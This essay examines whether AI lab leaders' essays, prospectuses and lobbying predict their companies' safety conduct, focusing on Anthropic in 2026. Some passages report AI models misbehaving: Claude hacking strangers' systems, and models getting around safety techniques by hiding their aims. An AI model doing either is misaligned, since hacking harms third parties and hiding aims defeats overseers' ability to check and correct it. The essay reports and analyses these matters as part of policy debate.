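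Alexander's own history contains a similar warning about OpenAI. Hedley recalled that whatever he said about avoiding an arms race, Greg Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This is one man's memory of conversations in 2017, but unlike most of the public essays, it concerns a real choice between cooperation and competition.

### Whether leaders act on their own beliefs

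In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) asks whether Amodei behaves as a worried person should, without disputing that he is worried. Soares isn't sure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because you expect to build it more safely than your competitors. But he thinks anyone who does this has a further duty "to do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*".

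A leader who says he can't stop AI development is using the race between labs as his excuse. If he means it, he should be trying harder than almost anyone to end the race, so outsiders can reasonably take a half-hearted effort as a sign that he minds the race less than he says.

Soares's clearest evidence is a September 2026 interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei instead talked about Jacob Coxon, a former employee, and said Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high". His colleague Evan Hubinger had answered the same question with a plain yes. Amodei may be more optimistic than Hubinger, or he may have been choosing his words for television two months before a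 share sale.

However, hardly anyone meets the standard of doing "everything in your power." Amodei had publicly called for slower development that same month, and eleven days after Soares's post he asked for a law that could block the training of dangerous models. He was doing something to change the circumstances, though probably not everything he could.

It is also easy for critics to judge a leader by their own beliefs instead of his. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a critical but sympathetic post, lists the beliefs that would make sense of Anthropic's conduct:

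- Aligning a superintelligence is probably not that hard.
- Totalitarian governments or rogue actors are reasonably likely to misuse AI, and this would be very bad.
- Powerful AI built in the West would not be bad in the same ways.
- Quick experiments solve research problems better than clever planning.
- People should make strong commitments only when they are confident that those are the right ones.

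Someone who believed all of this could build frontier models without hypocrisy. The last belief would also explain why Amodei's essays contain so few firm promises.

Eli Lifland's disagreement with Amodei has the same form. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the two countries to agree on a pause. Amodei seems to think the right choices at home could be enough. His plan is fairly careful given his own beliefs, though it would be reckless given Lifland's. Checking for consistency can expose a leader whose actions fit none of his stated beliefs, but it can't show whether those beliefs are true.

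### Reconstructing a strategy from conduct

Another approach is to ignore the essays at first and work out what plan would produce the company's behaviour. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, does this at length. The post appeared on LessWrong on 29 November, and its pseudonymous author thinks Anthropic's "revealed strategy" has three stages:

1. Race as fast as possible to the most capable AI that the company thinks it can control.
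2. Pause there, and "burn" the lead over competitors by spending it on alignment research.
3. Finish the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, and gamble on a pivotal act. This usually means a single decisive step that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI.

CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed but first gives six points in its favour:

- Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and this is one of the few fully worked-out plans for it.
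- The strategy might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment is negligible.
- People today are not very moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to gather power.
- In everyday use, Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's.
- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

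The third point may alarm more readers than it reassures. The last point is the claim behind Amodei's "race to the top", and it is hard to verify. *Two Anthropics* notes that rival labs now have similar safety frameworks but have also faced similar pressure from regulators, so they might have adopted the frameworks anyway.

CA23 first objects that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to give up. Whether a month is enough depends on how much AI can speed up safety research. If AI makes the work ten times as fast, a month's lead allows ten months of progress at today's pace. If the problem needs five years of work at today's pace, AI would have to make the work 60 times as fast to finish in a month.

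Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends the same basic plan as a "Plan C" for a world where nobody can arrange a global pause. Companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead as they can, stop at the last safe moment, and use their lead for research on models close to superintelligence. He prefers a global pause and calls Plan C dangerous, but thinks it would be foolish to give it up as a backup. CA23 largely agrees with him about what such a company would do, but not about whether the plan is wise.

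Anthropic's conduct so far can do little to confirm CA23's reconstruction, because a company that only wanted to win would also race to the front, buy enormous amounts of computing power and keep some safety staff. The two would act differently at the second stage, when a company that fits the reconstruction would have to stop and lose its lead. Anthropic has not yet reached that stage.

Amodei announced the six-week pretraining delay the day after CA23's post. A company strictly following the reconstructed strategy would have delayed later instead, when its models could do more of the alignment research. The delay is therefore slight evidence against "as fast as possible", unless Anthropic thinks it is already near the limit of what it can control.

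### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of AI safety, published nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to contradict its image. Amodei replied at length on X. Mowshowitz summarised the exchange:

| Calvin's items | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips; computing deals worth $500 billion; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business, from before his call for pacing |
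| Dropping its commitments to slow or stop alone; creating a weaker "compliance framework" with no binding rules on models used inside the company | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that played down Claude's hacking, later walked back; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; a leaked draft bill | "Could have been handled better" |

Amodei listed decisions, including publishing his June policy essay, that he said had helped safety and cost Anthropic money. The company supported SB 53, a California transparency law, when AI regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It paid for strict biological filters, delayed Mythos and fought the Pentagon. It also supported export controls, refused to sell to companies based in China, published long safety reports and gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

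Two opposing lists of nine items prove very little, because each man chose his own items. If a company makes 40 important decisions in a year and half of them favour safety, a critic and a defender can both fill a list without saying anything false. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a better method: asking how likely the whole record would be if the leaders cared more about winning than about catastrophe, and how likely if they were telling the truth. A reader can use the same comparison of two groups of leaders to judge how much a costly signal is worth.

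By that standard, Calvin's first four items are weak evidence. They show that Anthropic is moving fast, but Amodei has said for years that his strategy works only if the company is at the frontier, so a sincere leader with his beliefs would have done all four.

The dropped commitments are much stronger evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed it to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control, whatever its rivals did. The third version removed that commitment. A promise to stop is useful to outsiders because it takes away the company's flexibility, though Amodei may be right that a rigid rule written years ago could force a pointless halt. Without the promise, outsiders have lost one of their few reasons to trust Anthropic that didn't depend on its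 leaders' judgement. The November delay shows that Anthropic will still sometimes slow down alone, but it now does so only when it chooses.

Anthropic's letter to Congress is also evidence of its priorities. The company wrote that the incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers' systems were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". In December its own interpretability team listed such attacks among the behaviour it still needed to explain. The letter's explanation was therefore much too confident, and the error suited the company. Anthropic did correct the letter, which a company with no interest in the truth might not have done.

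Amodei's items also vary in strength as evidence. Publishing the policy essay required almost no sacrifice. Supporting export controls may have annoyed some people in Washington and the chip industry, but the controls also hold back Chinese competitors, whereas refusing Chinese customers only loses sales. The gift of stock is enormous, at $50 billion for every $1 trillion the company is worth. It may well do a lot of good, but giving away shares doesn't slow the development of AI.

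The Mythos delay is the only item on his list that directly held back a frontier model. Thompson's dates suggest that the general public waited about two months for a version with guardrails. A company that put speed first could have accepted that wait, especially if it was short of computing power or needed the time to finish the product.

Most of Amodei's examples therefore show that Anthropic will give up money, customers and political favour for its principles. They are much weaker evidence of whether it will give up its place at the frontier. Zarkesh had noticed the same gap from inside the company and was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked falling behind. The six-week delay in November does bear on that question, though Anthropic could delay without serious harm.

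Amodei called Calvin's comments constructive and said something would be wrong if people didn't harshly criticise a company of Anthropic's size every day. His response is to his credit, but it was also the obvious way for a chief executive to answer a respected critic weeks before a share sale.

### Whether a lab can just slow down

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Sacks told him and Altman that if they didn't want superintelligence built, they could simply agree not to build it. Sacks reasoned that their two companies are the frontier, so they can slow it whenever they like. He told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would override product liability. He thinks the threat of lawsuits and pressure from customers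 already discipline AI companies.

Sacks's argument is a useful test of motives. If a leader says that slowing down is urgent but won't start until the government grants him something, a reader should wonder whether he wants the slowdown or the concession more. Altman had accepted part of this argument when he said that labs could begin without waiting for a law or an exemption.

Liability restrains companies less than Sacks suggests. It applies only after the harm is done, and only if someone is left to sue and the company can pay. Its strength also depends on the law. Constantin points out that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so injured people won't have to prove that the developer was careless.

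The main reply to Sacks concerns coordination. In *Against SURA*, Alexander argues against the idea that a careful company must stop alone even if it expects its rivals to continue. Suppose the most careful lab is three months ahead of a careless one. If it stops for good, the careless lab catches up in three months and builds the dangerous system anyway, and the careful lab has wasted a lead it might have used for alignment research.

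Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who also signed the statement against Anthropic, thinks this attacks the weakest version of the idea. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a pause with conditions:

1. One frontier lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps also smaller-scale research on capabilities.
2. It defines the pause in its own terms, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits every company.
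3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them.
4. If other labs don't pause as well, it resumes training.

A lab that tried this and failed would lose weeks or months, but not its whole position. Irving also doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do. To keep such a promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have stopped, and he doesn't think companies tend to act on that kind of evidence.

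Since September, OpenAI and Anthropic have each stopped some training without a waiver or a new law, so Sacks was right that they could. But both pauses were short, and nobody has reported that either led a rival to stop. Sacks's argument is therefore strong against a leader who says he can't delay anything by a month, but weak against one who says he can't stop for two years while others carry on. A pause that long probably does need an agreement, and competitors who agree to limit their output risk breaking antitrust law.

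### Scorecards

Several organisations try to turn this sort of evidence into grades. The best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, counts leaders' statements as a small part of its assessment. The first edition, from December 2024, used 42 indicators in six areas. One indicator, under transparency and communication, covered what a company's leaders had said about catastrophic risks. Outside experts read the evidence and graded each area, so a warning essay did not earn a fixed number of points.

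Leaders' warnings about the danger of AI deserve a little credit but not much, since silence about it is stronger evidence than a warning. Scoring leaders on these warnings also assumes a particular theory of safety. Zuckerberg treats wide release as a form of safety, so a panel looking for warnings about catastrophe would probably give him a low mark, whether he was careless or simply disagreed with the panel's theory.

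The people who run a scorecard also have their own views. Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute and Anthony Aguirre runs it, and both signed the statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The experts on the Index's first panel nevertheless gave Anthropic a C, the highest overall grade of the six companies they assessed.

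## How well such texts predict conduct

Leaders get credit on scorecards for their statements on the assumption that these help predict what their companies will do. Nobody can test this properly on AI labs, because there are only a handful of them and their leaders have been writing for only about ten years. Researchers have tested it in other industries, where there are enough companies to compare, and the results are mixed.

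### Letters from 176 banks

In 2007 three marketing professors published a study of whether American retail banks innovated more when their chief executives paid attention to the future. They measured that attention using 867 annual letters from chief executives to shareholders, which 176 banks had published between 1990 and 1995. In these letters they counted 4,333 sentences that contained the word "will" and were about the future, or about 25 per bank. They then tracked how each bank took up Internet banking from 1996 to the start of 2004. Because the letters came first, a bank's success online could not have shaped what its chief executive wrote.

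Banks with more of these sentences did better on all three of the study's measures:

- Each extra sentence raised the rate at which banks registered a web address by 1.6%.
- It raised the rate at which they launched online banking by 1.8%.
- It went with 0.03 more features on the bank's site at the end of 2001, out of a possible five.

These effects are small per sentence but add up. A bank one standard deviation above the average had about 19 extra sentences, registered and launched at rates roughly 35% to 40% higher, and offered about half a feature more. The professors allowed for the size of the bank and the length of its letters, among other things. The result for features is much firmer than those for registering and launching, which are shaky because the professors accepted findings that chance alone would produce up to one time in ten.

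They argued that if public relations staff had written these letters purely to impress people, the letters would not have predicted anything. They also compared two large companies' letters with the agendas of their board meetings. One company's board spent 28.5% of its time on the future, and 7.9% of the sentences in its letters focused on the future. The figures for the other company were 11.9% and 6.6%. The letters ranked the companies in the same order as the agendas but showed a much smaller difference between them. With only two companies, the order would match by chance half the time.

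AI leaders' essays probably predict their companies' ambitions in the same way. Altman called OpenAI a superintelligence research company, and it has since spent accordingly. But the banks wanted to succeed online anyway, whereas putting safety first means giving something up. The bank executives also had no reason to fake their use of the word "will", because they didn't know anyone would count it, while AI executives know that people search their essays for signs of how seriously they take the danger.

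In 1995 Marlene Fiol compared companies' letters to shareholders with their internal planning documents and concluded that the letters were likely to be faithful on neutral matters, such as whether the writers were looking to the past or the future. A statement that safety comes first makes its author look good, so it is not neutral.

### Ethics words in annual reports

Loughran, McDonald and Yun (2009), in *A Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing*, searched the annual reports that American companies filed with the securities regulator between 1994 and 2006 for terms related to ethics. Companies that used such terms were more likely to be in industries such as tobacco, alcohol or gambling. They were also more likely to face class-action lawsuits, and they scored worse on corporate governance. The researchers concluded that managers who portray their companies as ethical are more likely to be misleading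 the public.

That conclusion is a little strong, because a tobacco company has more reason than a furniture company to write about ethics, and more people want to sue it, whether or not its managers are honest. Likewise, all the frontier AI labs sell a product that could be dangerous, so they all have reason to write about safety, and the study doesn't help readers tell a careful lab from a careless one. It does suggest that readers should give a lab very little credit for its vocabulary.

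The vocabulary has also become more common. Patacconi, Shamshur and Ulianiuk (2025) analysed letters from the chairs and chief executives of British public companies between 2000 and 2016. Over that time, the executives and chairs wrote less about shareholders and more about customers and society. Loughran and McDonald later studied the ethics codes of 350 large American companies with the philosopher James Otteson, and found that the language had become more moral over time, according to the Mendoza College of Business. Such language is weaker evidence about a company when most others use it too.

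### Whether anyone had to approve the promise

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement in which 181 of them promised to serve workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. If they meant it, this was a major change of direction, which a board of directors would normally approve. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, therefore asked the companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that answered, 47 said their board had not approved it.

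About three-quarters of the companies did not reply, though a company whose board had voted for the statement would probably have been glad to say so. Bebchuk and Tallarita thought the most likely explanation for the lack of board approval was that the chief executives did not see the statement as a commitment to change much. Some may have believed they already treated their workers and suppliers well, so there was nothing to approve. In either case, an outsider would have been wrong to expect the signatures to change anything.

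In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita later looked for changes following the Business Roundtable's stakeholder statement. Board Agenda's *Business Roundtable stakeholder statement mostly for show says study* (2021) reported from a draft that they found no "meaningful commitment". The two researchers suggested that the statement's main effect might be to protect executives from their shareholders and to head off regulation. Critics of the AI labs make the same accusation about calls to pace AI development.

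A promise that a company's board has formally adopted deserves more weight than a chief executive's personal essay, which nobody has to approve. By that standard, Zuckerberg's plan to have Meta's independent directors approve safety criteria would deserve more weight than the rest of his letter, if Meta carries it out.

The legal position is different, at least for Anthropic. About 70% of the American companies that signed the Roundtable's statement were incorporated in Delaware, according to *BRT's Stakeholder Capitalism* (2020). The state's chief justice had written in 2015 that directors must make shareholders' welfare "their sole end", so a board that took the statement literally might have been in legal trouble. Anthropic is also a Delaware company, but as a public benefit corporation it has directors who can lawfully give up profit for safety, though the law doesn't set an amount.

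### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 in a document called an S-1. People who buy shares can sue over a false or misleading statement in an S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them, a protection that readers of Amodei's essays do not have.

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose, which is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A duty to balance these interests doesn't rank them, so an investor who wants to know which comes first in a conflict has to look at who decides.

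The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects the majority of Anthropic's board. But the seven co-founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust looked more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. If so, what Amodei and his co-founders believe matters a great deal, which makes his essays more useful for predicting Anthropic's conduct than most chief executives' essays are for predicting their own companies' conduct.

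The S-1 is in some ways more pessimistic about safety than the essays. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that the company warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work. The company also wrote that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Eighteen months earlier, Amodei had set a goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

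In *Anthropic's IPO statement*, Carpenter (2026) quotes another admission, that Anthropic might not notice "a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until afterwards. This is a problem for a company that promises to pace itself, since it has to know how fast it is going.

A company can be sued if it leaves out a risk that comes true, but it loses very little by listing one that never does. Lawyers therefore list nearly every risk, and "may decline" is a warning rather than a forecast. The warnings in Anthropic's S-1 therefore don't prove that its lawyers are more worried than Amodei. A company risks about as little by admitting danger in an S-1 as in an essay, though for a different reason. Statements about the company's plans are more informative, because investors will hold the company to them.

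Those statements are more about speed than delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic, in its planned prospectus, called the returns on its safety spending unclear and stressed that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive. Mowshowitz thought the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and read Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals without it.

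In September Amodei had given recursive self-improvement as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. It can be both the company's greatest danger and its best hope of staying ahead. Readers of the essay learned mainly about the danger, while investors learned that Anthropic expects to need recursive self-improvement. Anyone who read only one of the two texts would have had a badly incomplete idea of the company's plans.

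Anthropic's spending commitments make a long pause look unlikely, because the company can afford six weeks without pretraining far more easily than two years. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, and if that growth continues, the burden will be lighter than it sounds.

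Five weeks after filing the S-1, Anthropic postponed pretraining. This would have surprised anyone who relied on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, that Anthropic would not pace itself alone. Amodei's September essay did not promise a delay either, but it gave a better idea of what was coming. Investors can sue a company over what it says in a filing, so cautious lawyers will leave out voluntary sacrifices until they are certain.

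Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the company had written little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. His complaint is about the law, which requires such filings to disclose risks to shareholders. A company would have to describe even a disaster that killed a million people as a threat to its share price. Anthropic warned, for instance, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

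### What Anthropic asked of Congress

Ten days before Anthropic filed the S-1, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. The draft is useful evidence because a bill has to define "dangerous", while an essay can call for the power to stop dangerous models without defining the word. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the draft's main terms, which are narrower than those in Amodei's June essay.

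| | "Policy on the AI Exponential" (June 2026) | Draft bill (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When the government could block a model | Tests reveal an unacceptable risk | The model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed these up | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control |
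| Who would test | A government agency, or a private organisation that it authorises and inspects | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the labs may pay |

The word "imminent" probably matters more than the numbers. Suppose evaluators think there is a 2% chance that a new model will help someone start a pandemic within three years. Most people would call that unacceptable, and under the June proposal the government could have blocked the model. Under the draft, Anthropic's lawyers could argue that a 2% chance spread over three years is not imminent, and they might win.

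The figures of 50 people and $1 billion mirror California's AI laws, including SB 53, so Anthropic did not invent them to suit itself. But SB 53 is a transparency law that uses the figures to decide which risks a company has to assess and report, and a threshold that works well for that purpose may be much too high for deciding when to stop a release.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent. It seemed to him that business interests had won out over safety, and he feared that passing a weak law would use up the political opportunity for a strong one.

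Whether the draft would have made things worse depends on what officials could do without it. The government had already blocked one of Anthropic's models that summer by improvising with other powers, and a law defining when it may block a model would have limited such improvisation. This would have helped Anthropic and any other company facing officials with a grudge. Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism in June. Still, a company with good reasons for wanting limits on the government can set them too tightly.

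Anthropic's explanation changed as the criticism grew. A spokesperson first defended the draft as "sensible policies" that represented the framework the company had promoted since June. By 20 October Anthropic had promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 7 December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that he described it as less than a formal bill and acknowledged mistakes.

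If Amodei's account is right, he had not read the draft, so it is weak evidence of his own priorities. But it also means that his staff could take Congress a weaker proposal than the one he had published, and a spokesperson could defend it, without his reading it. This should lower a reader's confidence that his essays predict what Anthropic will lobby for. In his second essay on pacing, six weeks after the leak, he asked for powers well beyond those in the draft. He may have wanted them all along, or the backlash may have changed his position.

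A more charitable reading is that the draft was a compromise. Lobbyists often write what they think a legislature will pass, and a modest law might save more lives than a strict bill that fails. Anthropic could have made that argument openly, but its spokesperson presented the draft as the company's real position.

### Leaders who write little

Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg get most of the scrutiny because they publish most of the essays. Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and the heads of the Chinese labs publish few long texts about risk, but this does not necessarily mean that they care less about it.

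In the invented example of 200 lab leaders, the lack of a warning essay reduced the chance that a leader puts safety first from 50% to 20%. That example assumed that all of them write long essays. If half of each group never did, about 52 of the 100 safety-first leaders and 60 of the 100 speed-first ones would publish no warning, and silence would reduce the chance only to about 47%. A leader's silence is therefore easier to interpret if we know whether he usually writes and what he says elsewhere.

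Hassabis mostly gives his views in speech rather than in writing. In 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as did Altman and Amodei. In September 2026 he quickly backed Amodei's call for pacing. Google DeepMind publishes much more about safety than he does, much of it under its researchers' names, including a paper of about 145 pages from April 2025 on the technical side of making AGI safe.

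Hassabis has signed few policy texts, and one of them is less reassuring. In February 2025 he and his colleague James Manyika published a post explaining changes to Google's AI principles, after the company dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, which is close to Amodei's position. Hassabis also has less power over Google than Amodei has over Anthropic. Even if he wrote a long essay putting safety first, he would still report to Sundar Pichai, and the company's founders would still control most of the votes.

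Musk writes constantly, but in short posts. He has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive, and in 2014 he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking labs to pause. He could say that he would have paused if everyone else had, but he had incorporated a competitor, xAI, that same month, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

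In August 2024 Musk supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed and that would have applied to his own company, xAI. Yet in July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish with a new model, and published one more than a month later. His record is a good reason not to judge a lab by how frightening its leader's warnings are.

Some of Elon Musk's private messages are public because of his legal fight with OpenAI. In December 2018 he told its leaders that without a dramatic change in resources it had no chance of mattering compared with Google. He was paying close attention to which company was ahead, even though he thought AI might destroy humanity.

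The Chinese leaders' priorities are the hardest to infer. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews. In one with the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024, he mostly discussed original research, open models and his aim of reaching AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech in September 2025 in which he called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the goal. Neither the interview nor the speech focused on catastrophic risk. But in December 2024 DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments organised by an industry association.

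Chinese executives also have reasons for silence that Amodei does not. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech, and within two weeks they halted the record share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. Executives who saw that are unlikely to publish a 20,000-word essay on how the state should govern AI. They may also see less need for one, since China already requires companies to assess and register chatbots before offering them to the public, although officials care mainly about political content. Outsiders can therefore conclude very little from these executives' silence.

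### Who wrote the text

A leader may not have chosen every word he publishes. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 directs copies to 14 people at two law firms and the company. The professors who studied the banks acknowledged that management teams often help write shareholder letters, and that critics suspect public relations departments of writing much of them.

Altman ended "Planning for AGI and beyond" by thanking the people who had reviewed drafts, including Nate Soares, one of the most pessimistic people in AI safety, and two senior executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Each reviewer could ask him to soften something, so the published essay may be weaker evidence of what Altman thought and stronger evidence of what OpenAI was prepared to defend in public.

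A Slack message that Amodei typed in a hurry is better evidence of how frightened he is than an edited text, but promises that remained after legal review are a better guide to what Anthropic will do. For example, the pledge to admit embedded evaluators was unconditional in Amodei's September essay and, on Mowshowitz's reading, in the S-1, and Anthropic has begun to keep it. Much less has come of the rest of the September plan, which was conditional in both texts.

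A reader usually can't tell what an editor removed. If an essay gives no date for a safety goal, the author may never have had one in mind, or a lawyer may have struck it out. These possibilities imply different things about the author, but the effect on conduct is the same, since nobody can hold the company to a date it never published.

AI now makes authorship even harder to judge. When Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, he said it might be the last piece of its kind he wrote with no AI help. A long, careful essay used to show at least that a busy executive had spent many hours thinking about the subject. With a good model, an executive can produce one in an afternoon, so length and polish are weaker evidence of thought than they were when Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace".
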